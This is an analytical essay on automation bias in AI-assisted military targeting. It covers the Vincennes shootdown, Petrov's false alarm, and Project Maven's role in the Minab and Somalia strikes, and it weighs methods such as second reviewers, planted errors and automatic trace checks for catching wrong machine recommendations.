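The crew could have checked the altitude in seconds. The operators' consoles showed it in real time, though the large screens did not, and the captain's main adviser on air defence had a console directly in front of him. He passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console. He later said of the men who gave him the report, "I had no reason to doubt them." The captain was watching the gunboats and relied on his adviser. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire.

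Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It recorded a steady climb and a transponder code that both civilian and military aircraft use, and people had to interpret them. The inquiry's findings therefore don't support Kahn and colleagues' statement that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which makes it seem that the crew overruled the machine. Most of the crew failed to compare the correct data with what their colleagues were shouting, rather than rejecting it. The inquiry thought the captain might not have fired if the system had been his only source.

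The officer who suggested a commercial aircraft voiced this doubt to the right person about three minutes before the launch. But nobody had a duty to investigate the doubt, and the label "F-14" stayed on the screen. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, also judged that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it wasn't giving off radar signals, and turned his attention to another plane.

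The task force commander's agreement added little protection because he had no live data link to the ship and could not verify any of its reports.

The burden of proof was also on anyone who thought the aircraft was harmless. The crew first classified it as "unidentified assumed hostile". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the captain had every right to connect it with the gunboats "until proved otherwise", and that the proof never came. It is hard to see what would have counted as proof. Crowe dismissed the civilian air corridor and the transponder code as evidence because an attacker could use either as a disguise. The crew treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility, but he was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the frequency the ship was using to call him.

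American commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Nobody fully explained the error. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress the operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, and the inquiry also thought he might have confused altitude with range. All of this comes from the American military's investigation of itself, and Iran never accepted the conclusion that it shared the blame.

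### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov doubted a machine and acted on his doubt. He was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. Much of the story comes from interviews he gave years later, so the details are less certain than those of the Vincennes incident.

Petrov heard a siren and saw a message that the United States had launched a missile. Over the next few minutes the system reported four more. He could ask the specialists who watched the satellite images, and they saw no missiles, although the light made it hard to see anything. He could also wait for the ground radars, but these could not detect a missile for several more minutes. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real, and he had no power to launch anything himself. He told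 them it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

He gave several reasons for his decision, including that he expected a real attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and knew that the satellite system was new and had faults. Even so, he later put the odds of a real attack at about even. At those odds, calling it a false alarm makes sense if wrongly reporting an attack is worse than wrongly dismissing one. He could reasonably think it was, because radar would have revealed a real attack within minutes, while his superiors might have answered a false one with nuclear weapons. The captain of the Vincennes thought wrongly dismissing an attack was worse, because he believed he could lose his ship by waiting.

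Petrov expected a first strike to be large. This was a sensible guess about American strategy, but it did not verify anything. An officer who expected a small first strike might have confirmed the warning on the same data.

People also disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Popular accounts say he prevented a nuclear war. In 2006 Russia's mission to the United Nations said that no single person could have started or prevented one, because a decision to retaliate required confirmation from several systems. If so, other checks might have caught the error even if Petrov had confirmed the warning. But he could not know how calmly his superiors would use those checks when relations with Washington were extremely tense.

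His superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log during the alarm. He believed they could not reward him without embarrassing the people who had built the system.

### Rank, company and blame

Research on airline crews and nurses suggests that people find it hard to correct a superior. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 serious airline accidents in which crews had made errors. In 31 of them, a crew member had failed to notice or challenge another's mistake. The captain was at the controls in more than 80 percent of the accidents, although captains and first officers usually take turns. This may be because first officers were reluctant to correct captains, but captains may also have taken the harder flights.

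In an experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 hospital nurses and told them to give a patient twice the maximum dose printed on a drug's label. Twenty-one were on their way to give it when a researcher stopped them. In 1977 Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson repeated the experiment with a drug the nurses knew well and let them talk to colleagues. Only two of 18 were ready to give the overdose. The two experiments differed in several ways, so they can't show how much talking to colleagues helped. But they suggest that obedience to rank depends heavily on whether people know enough to object and have someone to ask.

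Having a second person present doesn't always help people catch errors. Skitka's students followed as many wrong instructions with a co-pilot as without one. A group of machines can also create pressure to agree. In *Humans Conform to Robots* (2018), Nicole Salomons and colleagues had 30 people play a guessing game with three robots. Players who could see the robots' answers changed their own to match 29 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those who couldn't. The experiment was small, and the game had no objectively right answers. But an analyst who sees the label "command post" in three programs may feel similar pressure, even if all three copied it from one database.

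Accountability can make people more careful, depending on what they have to account for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students showed less automation bias when they expected to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A headquarters that asks its analysts to justify only how many targets they processed is unlikely to get the same benefit.

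Blame may also fall more heavily on those who reject a machine's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. When an AI system had recommended the standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less harshly for following the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not similarly reduce the blame. If officers come to see the software's list as the normal way to choose targets, agreeing with it will probably be safer for their careers.

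Few people faced formal blame for the three shootdowns. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado and that nobody faced discipline. Hawley writes that after the loss of the F/A-18, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer at battalion headquarters because he had not aborted the interceptor in flight. Central Command later announced that no disciplinary action was warranted. Crist sent the air-defence adviser on the Vincennes a letter of censure for not checking his information, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

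Hawley thinks it is wrong to lay too much blame on operators who did what the Army trained them to do, and he traces their errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. That is a good argument against punishing the operators, but it doesn't remove the imbalance, since Petrov was right and still got a reprimand.

The crews who fired probably feared for their lives more than for their careers. The analyst is in no such danger, so rank and blame may matter more in her case. No study described here put a junior officer in her position, where she thinks a machine's recommendation is wrong but her commander wants to follow it.

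### Contestable AI by design

Some researchers want developers to build ways of objecting into AI systems from the start. *Contestable AI by Design* (2023), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, draws together earlier work into a framework for doing this. It deals mainly with people affected by automated decisions, such as someone whose benefit application was rejected by software. For some fully automated decisions, European data protection law already gives these people the right to have a human intervene, to put their own view and to contest the result.

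Under the framework, a contestable system should have built-in safeguards, let people intervene in a decision while it is being made, explain its behaviour, accept requests for human review, and give outsiders tools to examine it. Alfrink and colleagues add practices for developers, such as monitoring the system after release. They want developers to treat objections as information about faults, so that a single complaint leads to a correction that also protects the next person.

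Much of this would suit a military reviewer. She needs a channel for objections, which a screen with only a "concur" button doesn't provide. The channel should record her reason, put the strike on hold, and pass the correction to whoever maintains the database, so that the clinic isn't recommended as a target again the next night.

She also needs somebody with a duty to answer. On the Vincennes, the captain raised his hand to acknowledge the doubt but did not resolve it. A stricter rule would have required somebody else to look into it and report back, and a glance at a console would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The climb would have cast doubt on the attack without proving that the plane was an airliner.

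The second look should come from somebody who has not approved the recommendation and can get different information. The task force commander who agreed to the Vincennes's plan had neither data of his own nor time to get any. A second officer who opened the clinic's database entry would only read the same label again, while one who ordered a new photograph might see the patients. A second look can work even after an operation has begun, as it did when officials re-examined the false report on the Chinese ship.

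Yee-Kuang Heng, who studies international security, suggests that governments deciding whether to go to war could limit automation bias by training people to challenge assumptions and groupthink, and by relying on internal audit trails, intelligence partnerships and links between agencies. He offers these as avenues for research rather than tested remedies.

A second look at every objection would be time-consuming but feasible. On the earlier figures, the analyst objects to 120 of 1,000 recommendations, and 90 of those objections are mistaken. At half an hour each, the second looks would take 60 hours, a quarter of the 240 working hours that 20 people have in a day. Checking all 1,000 targets that thoroughly would take 500 hours. The second looks could also keep many of the 90 good targets from being dropped by mistake, but they would not catch the 70 errors to which nobody objected.

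The largest difference between a benefits office and a headquarters is who can object. A woman who loses a benefit knows that she has lost it, has better information about her income than the software does, and can usually get the money back if she wins. The clinic's staff could establish what their building is with one phone call, but they don't know that it is on a list, and no appeal can reverse a strike. The analyst has to object on their behalf, with far less information than they have.

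Hospitals and aid agencies can sometimes give armed forces their coordinates in advance. Médecins Sans Frontières had done this for its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, before an American gunship attacked it on 3 October 2015 and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. According to the US military's investigation, the gunship opened fire at 02:08, and an American officer took a call from the organisation at 02:20. His headquarters did not realise the mistake until 02:37, after the gunship had stopped firing.

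## Methods for raising the share of errors caught

At the headquarters, the analyst reads the label "probable command post" before she has looked at the images of the building. The software could instead hide the label until she has looked at them and recorded what she thinks the building is.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

If the analyst answers first, she can compare her answer with the system's and open the traces for the cases where they disagree. This mainly raises P(look), because she can spend her time on the cases most likely to be wrong.

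Suppose that analysts working unaided judge 80 percent of buildings correctly, whether or not the software is right about them. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the analysts will disagree with 80 of the wrong ones and 180 of the right ones. First opinions at five minutes each take 83 hours, and half-hour checks of the 260 disagreements take another 130. Twenty people with 240 working hours between them could just manage this if they did nothing else. At the earlier rates of 70 percent for seeing the error and 85 percent for acting in time, they would catch about 48 percent of the errors. If they instead spent all their hours on half-hour checks of randomly chosen targets, they would catch at most 29 percent.

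The gain disappears if the analysts form their first opinions from the same outdated database the software uses. If they are right about only 30 percent of the buildings the software gets wrong, they catch about 18 percent of the errors, fewer than random checks would catch.

Experiments support having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo et al., 2024), people judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment. However, the benefit may not come from better detection of errors. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and those who recorded a provisional answer first seemed more suspicious of the AI rather than better at spotting its errors, since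 they were less likely to agree with it whether it was right or wrong.

Recording an answer first did not make the radiologists slower, but when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. The headquarters would need a rule requiring a check whenever the analyst and the AI disagree, because otherwise the analyst may trust her first answer.

Even with the label hidden, the analyst still knows that the software put the building on a list of targets. The headquarters could mix in some buildings that the software did not select, so that she can infer less from a building being on the list, but she would then have more buildings to review.

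### Prompts that force reflection

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They asked 199 people to make meals healthier by replacing the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

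People in the three groups that faced an obstacle followed the AI's wrong suggestions significantly less often than people who were only given an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so the reviewers who most need the obstacles may benefit least from them.

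A 30-second wait for each of 1,000 targets adds up to 8.3 hours for each reviewer in the chain. For an analyst, a lawyer and a commander together, that is 25 hours, or about a tenth of the 240 available. This is a modest amount of time, but a pause can't help a reviewer who has only the label to consider.

Prompts that people can ignore have done worse. Showing Skitka's students the word "Verify" on the screen made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues, writing on automation bias, report that the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to make the alerts more prominent and to suspend the steering function for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later the American road-safety regulator opened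 an investigation that covered the new software.

### Arguing the other side

A headquarters could require the analyst to write down the best case that the building is civilian. This should help her see an error once she has looked, because it makes her search for evidence that the system didn't mention.

Intelligence agencies teach a more formal version, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, marks which evidence is inconsistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. If she is deciding whether a building is a command post or a clinic, vehicles in the yard don't help because they fit both. A public entrance with a queue of patients counts heavily against the command post.

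The method did poorly in a test with professionals. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem with known probabilities. Those who had just trained in the method and used it were better at assessing which information was useful, but their final judgments were slightly less accurate than those of the other analysts. The researchers cut the average error by 61 percent with a statistical correction, which adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and then averaged them across analysts.

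In an experiment published by Sílvia Mamede and colleagues in 2010, recently seen cases misled 36 hospital doctors in training into giving wrong diagnoses. Their diagnoses improved after they went back over the cases and listed the evidence for and against each diagnosis, along with any expected signs that were missing. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy funded research on decisions under stress. As part of it, Marvin Cohen, Jared Freeman and Bryan Thompson taught naval officers to imagine that an infallible crystal ball had told them their assessment was wrong, and to explain how that could be. Trained officers noticed more conflicting evidence and thought of more alternative explanations.

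That exercise works well for the clinic case. The question "It is not a command post, so why are there vehicles in the yard?" has an obvious possible answer, which the analyst can check in a photograph.

Software can also supply the counter-argument. Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate in groups making decisions with an AI's help, and found that arguing against the AI's recommendation could make the groups' reliance on the AI more appropriate. But a language model can write a persuasive case against any target, including the 900 correct ones. If the case for "clinic" is equally persuasive every time, it only makes the analyst more suspicious in general.

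### Planted errors

In a practice called threat image projection, airport scanner software inserts pictures of guns or bombs into X-ray images of real passengers' bags. The software notifies the security officer that the weapon was artificial, whether she marks it or misses it, and the airport gets a running record of how many she catches.

A targeting headquarters could measure the share of errors its reviewers catch by inserting recommendations it knows are false. For example, it could list a hospital as an "ammunition store", with a realistic trace. Few other methods would let it measure this share without waiting for evidence from actual strikes.

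The measurement takes time. To estimate a catch rate of 30 percent to within 10 points either way, with 95 percent confidence, the headquarters needs about

1.96² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.1² ≈ 81 planted errors.

With one planted error a day, that takes almost three months for a single analyst but about four days for a group of 20. Planting errors would also make errors more common. If the analyst reviews 60 targets a day and one in a hundred is wrong, one planted error a day raises the share of wrong targets from 1 percent to about 2.6 percent.

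Laboratory work suggests that planting errors could raise the catch rate as well as measure it. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. The one that worked was a short burst of practice in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. Afterwards, people stayed willing to report targets when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. The headquarters could start each shift with ten minutes of practice on a set of recommendations, half of them wrong.

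High scores on planted errors don't guarantee a safe checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, years after airports began planting images in scans. A planted image tests whether a screener recognises a weapon on a scan, but an attempt to carry one through also tests the body search and the response to an alarm. Similarly, a planted recommendation with an obviously old date would not test whether an analyst can catch a wrong entry that looks recent.

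Planting false targets in a live system is also dangerous. The software has to remove each one before anybody can strike it, even if all three reviewers have approved it. An analyst who sees something odd may assume it is another test, so she needs to treat every objection as real until the system identifies it as a test.

### Training on the system's failures

People seem to learn less from being told about someone else's error than from encountering one themselves. In the life-support experiments by Manzey and colleagues, the catch rate was 95 percent among students who had seen the aid fail early on and 80 percent among the rest, although the samples were small. In a 2008 study with 24 participants, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who encountered failures during training checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

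Explaining automation errors to people can also help. When Skitka told students about the two kinds, the share of wrong instructions they caught rose from 36 to 57 percent, but they missed as many unannounced events as before.

Both approaches make people check more, but a more specific kind of training tells them where to check. Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong (2023) told people which kinds of case an AI tended to get wrong, in tasks that included classifying satellite images. Across three experiments with 225 people, these descriptions could raise accuracy, partly by helping people spot the AI's failures and partly by making them rely on it more where it was good. The headquarters might tell its analysts, for example, that half of the system's errors involve entries more than five years old. An analyst can learn this in a minute, but somebody first has to collect the errors.

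Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2023) showed that people may need practice before advice on when to rely on an AI helps them. In their experiment, people looked for traffic lights in blurry photographs with an AI's help. A short course teaching this advice raised their accuracy by about 5 percent. People who got the same advice during the task, without the course, did worse and took longer.

*The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) argues that military users need to understand why AI makes mistakes that people would not. In its example, a riddle states that a surgeon is a boy's father, but a language model answered that the surgeon was his mother, because its training data contained many versions of a similar riddle in which that was the right answer. A targeting model might similarly label any building beside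 a naval base as military because nearly all such buildings in its training data were.

Stadelmann and colleagues also point out that a model still gives an answer when a case is unlike anything in its training data. Users can't learn every unusual case in advance, but they can learn to be wary of the model's answers in places and seasons that the developers never tested. This argument is based on how the technology works, and the researchers did not test whether teaching this to users improves decisions.

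West Point cadets followed fewer of an AI's wrong answers than civilians did, but that comparison can't show that training was the cause.

Training also goes out of date. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards for users, and note that drivers often learn about a car's new automated functions from a written note with a software update, with no exam. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. About half of them are new to the system, and the others learned a version that has since changed. One day of training for 100,000 people takes 800,000 hours, or more than 400 working years. Training would take far fewer hours if the Pentagon trained only those who review targets.

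### A second reviewer

Cancer screening offers the largest body of evidence for a second reviewer. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. A review by Jacqueline Dinnes and colleagues (2001) found that this detected between 3 and 11 more cancers per 10,000 women than a single reading. More women were called back for further tests when one radiologist's suspicion was enough, and fewer when the two had to settle their disagreements first. The headquarters must also decide whether one objection is enough to stop a strike.

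A second check can easily become a formality. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check most of these doses, and one nearly always did, but only about 1 percent of the required checks were independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded. These doses were no less likely to contain an error than doses that only one nurse had checked.

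The second reviewer should not know whether the first approved the target, and ideally should not see the software's label either. Reviewing targets this way takes a lot of staff time. Harper reports that Maven helped the US military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day. An independent half-hour review of each would have taken 171 hours a day. If each reviewer could spend nine hours of a 12-hour shift reviewing, that would have required 19 reviewers a day. The first day, with some 1,000 targets, would have required about 56.

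Those are small numbers for a force with 100,000 Maven users, but qualified people may be hard to find. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career for two decades and that by 2017 he could barely fill such jobs.

Before the strike on the school in Minab, the Pentagon had cut the staff who work on preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 percent, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which retells Bloomberg's investigation. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school before the strike. Such a specialist would have asked a different question from the analysts and might have looked at different data, though nobody can know whether that would have been enough to catch the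 error.

A headquarters with too few staff to review every target twice could use software to choose which targets get a second reviewer. In a Swedish trial, Kristina Lång and colleagues (2023) compared the usual two readings of every mammogram with a system in which AI scored each one for risk. Two radiologists then read the high-risk scans and one read the rest. Among some 80,000 women, radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the other group. The rate of false alarms was the same, and the AI group required 44 percent less reading. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the scans, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of assigning second readers by risk.

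### Checking the trace automatically

Software can open every trace, which no group of 20 people can do on a busy day. It can check the date of each entry against a limit, look for the building on a public map and check whether a cited report contains the claim. For these checks, P(look) rises to nearly 100 percent. The reviewer still has to take the warning seriously and act on it.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code and tested it on AI-written code into which people had inserted mistakes. The model caught more of these mistakes than paid human reviewers did, but it also flagged problems that did not exist. People working with the model flagged fewer of these false problems than the model did alone.

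False alarms add up quickly when a checker runs many tests. Stadelmann and colleagues describe an inspection model that is right about 95 percent of images but has to examine 30 images of each object. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per object is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 78.5 percent.

By the same arithmetic, a checker that runs 30 tests on each target, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per test, would flag nearly four in five of the correct targets. Reviewers would soon stop reading the flags. Hospitals have this problem with software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions. A review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of the warnings.

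### How Maven changed after Minab

The US military chose this method after the school strike. Palantir worked with Central Command and the Pentagon office responsible for Maven to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. According to Erfan, Palantir told Bloomberg that the new functions look for "factors that would disqualify a target" and for mistakes that human reviewers missed. Central Command also tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike, and added more publicly available (open-source) intelligence to show civilian activity nearby.

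For a case like Minab, checking targets against open-source data is probably the most valuable change, because public sources already showed the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts had proposed automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps and flagging conflicts for a person to resolve. A fresh review of planned targets addresses a different weakness, which is that American planners had drawn up lists of Iranian targets long before the war, so some entries may have been out of date.

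The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that targeting platforms of this kind could already flag old data and prompt a further check, if their users configured them to. If commanders bypassed warnings about old data, as reported, more warnings will not be enough unless someone has to respond to them before a strike can go ahead.

Maven still can't correct the military's official databases, and Pentagon officials stress that it doesn't select or remove targets on its own. Even if it flags the clinic and the commander removes the building from the day's list, another headquarters that uses the same database may propose it again. The system meant to replace the target database is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder. Letting software rewrite the official record would also be risky, because one wrong correction would reach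 everyone who relies on it.

The changes could also make people less careful. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays Bloomberg's finding that some people at Central Command had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. Some had assumed that it flagged stale records when it did not. Now that it does, they have more reason to take the absence of a flag as a sign that nothing is wrong, which can lead to errors of omission.

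None of the published accounts reports how many of Maven's wrong recommendations the system now flags, or how many correct ones it flags. The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still fear that bad intelligence could lead to deadly mistakes.

### When checkers repeat the same mistake

Two checks catch many more errors than one only if they miss different errors. Albergotti notes that in the Minab case, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones. Adding more reviewers who relied on the same outdated information would not have given any of them more reason to doubt it.

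Suppose that 40 of 100 wrong recommendations come from mistakes in the official database and 60 from other causes, such as misread photographs. A checker that relies on the database catches 54 of the 60 but none of the 40, so it misses 46 errors. The headquarters then adds another checker.

| Second checker | Errors it would catch alone | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Another that relies on the database | 54 | 41 |
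| One that uses fresh photographs and catches half of every kind | 50 | 23 |

Two database checkers together miss almost twice the 21 percent of errors (0.46 × 0.46) they would miss if they worked independently, because both miss all 40 of the database errors. The checker with fresh photographs catches slightly fewer errors on its own, but when added to a database checker, it catches more than four times as many of the remaining errors as a second database checker does.

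John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed in 1986 that independently written versions of ordinary software can fail on the same inputs. They had 27 programmers independently write a simplified version of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. In a million tests, two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if their failures were independent. The programmers had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

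Language models share blind spots. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checking model from a different supplier may therefore help less than giving it different data.

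People and software make different kinds of mistakes, as Stadelmann and colleagues argue, which is a good reason to combine them. A person would probably notice an answer as strange as the one about the surgeon. But an analyst and a model that both read "command post" in the official record can make the same mistake for the same reason.

### Ranking the methods

The table ranks the methods by the strength of the evidence that they help people catch a machine's wrong recommendations. The order is a judgment, because researchers have tested the methods on different tasks and seldom compared them directly.

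| Method | Evidence | Main cost | Tests with military or intelligence staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training on failures** | Higher catch rates in small controlled experiments | Training time, repeated after updates | Only the comparison of cadets with civilians |
| **Judging first** | Less agreement with wrong advice, but also with right advice | Time, good targets rejected | Cadets judged first, but nobody compared the two orders |
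| **Forced reflection** | Less over-reliance in an experiment with 199 people | Delay, annoyed users | None among the experiments above |
| **Independent second reviewer** | Strong in cancer screening, indirect for AI errors | Skilled staff | Pooled judgments helped intelligence analysts |
| **Planted errors** | Good for measurement, laboratory support for improvement | Risk that a false target escapes | None among the experiments above |
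| **Automatic checking** | Good results on code, no published catch rate for Maven | False alarms, shared mistakes | In use at Central Command |
| **Counter-arguments** | Mixed | Analysts' time, good targets rejected | Naval officers and intelligence analysts |

Automatic checking against fresh, independent data may well catch more errors than any amount of training, because it covers every target and isn't affected by fatigue. It ranks low because the ranking is based on published evidence rather than potential, and nobody has published the numbers that would show this advantage.

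A headquarters could measure some of those numbers itself. If 20 reviewers each get one planted error a day, they will see 180 in nine days. If half of the reviewers use a new method, 180 errors are about enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 30 to 50 percent.

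## Records after the event, responsibility and the law

Suppose these methods all fail and aircraft bomb the clinic at 07:20. That afternoon, an investigator sees in the log that the analyst approved the recommendation forty seconds after opening it, and that nobody had verified the underlying database entry for six years. From this she can work out where the mistake came from, who had a chance to stop it and what the headquarters should change.

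Traces are worth keeping even if reviewers seldom use them in time, because they can help investigators afterward. Investigators have used flight recorders from crashed aircraft to make later flights safer. They also used the tapes from the Vincennes to establish that the airliner was climbing when the crew believed it was descending.

In the earlier example, three of the six errors on each day's list come from old database entries. If reviewers catch 30 percent of errors, about two of those three get through every day. An investigator who compared the records of several bad strikes would probably notice the old dates, and the headquarters could then require a new photograph for every old entry. About 21 of these errors will have got through if it adopts that rule after ten days, and about 420 if it takes 200 days.

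Investigators also have to find out what the building was. Air Force Times describes a US Air Force targeting AI that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, though its confidence ratings were 90 percent. The general who disclosed this blamed the training data. Nobody could have discovered the problem without knowing the correct answers.

### Who reads the records, and what happens next

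*Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) lists six kinds of people who may need an explanation of an AI system, including its creators, its operators and examiners such as auditors. It proposes a single layered record from which each person can take what she needs. The analyst needs the date of the clinic's entry within seconds. An examiner needs the software version and all the model's inputs, and can spend a month studying them.

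Examiners can use a record only if they can find it. On the night of 2 February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped to identify threats. One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence, which did not explain the circumstances.

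In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), the monitoring group Airwars reports that it and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive investigation had found no indication of AI at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those that the technology officer had described. Either no record linked the software to the strike, or one existed but the people answering questions about the civilian's death could not access it.

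Investigators may also never examine the technology behind the choice of target. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and reports that none of them did. The US agency that runs Maven's image analysis has since created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. The label could help if it stays attached when somebody copies the finding into a target file.

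An investigation can also use its records well and still miss the problem. In April 2018, an American drone strike near El Buur, Somalia, killed a woman named Luul and her young daughter, Mariam. The military's internal inquiry acknowledged the two deaths but found that its staff had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). If they had, the obvious next step is to examine the procedures. The Nation's *The US Military Ignores and Neglects the Civilian Victims* adds that the family had never seen the inquiry's report when they met a journalist who had obtained a copy.

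Secrecy makes all of this hard to check from outside. *Contestable Military AI* calls the result a double black box, because the software is opaque and the armed forces don't disclose how they use it. The Intercept (2020) found in internal documents that US Africa Command tracked seven reports in the first half of 2019 of attacks in Somalia that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Tracking a report doesn't mean that the command believed it, but it publicly acknowledged no civilian casualties there for the whole year. The command stopped releasing casualty estimates in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

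A legal duty to report can lead a military to acknowledge civilian deaths. In a review that Congress requires, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) notes that the review leaked to the media before it was available online. But Rainforest Journalism Fund cites a 2020 study that found most incidents of civilian casualties since 2001 had not been investigated.

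Palantir and Central Command changed Maven while the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike was still unpublished. The military can therefore learn from its records and make corrections in private, but outsiders can't tell whether it identified the right cause or whether the changes work.

### Early Maven in Somalia

In *Maven's dawn*, a November 2026 study for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) tried to find out from public sources what happened when the US military began using AI in targeting. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military brought Maven's computer vision to an airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after.

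According to *Appendix A* (2023), Airwars compiles reports of strikes from American and Somali media, military statements, Amnesty International, freedom-of-information requests and Somali social media. The figures below come from The Intercept's version of the study, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated.

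| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| **Alleged US strikes** | 64 | 153 |
| **Minimum civilian deaths** | 25 | 79 |
| **Deaths per strike** | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| **Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries** | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the rise in deaths per strike.

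The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones did so, the difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to 17.

Several other changes around the same time could each have raised the number of deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

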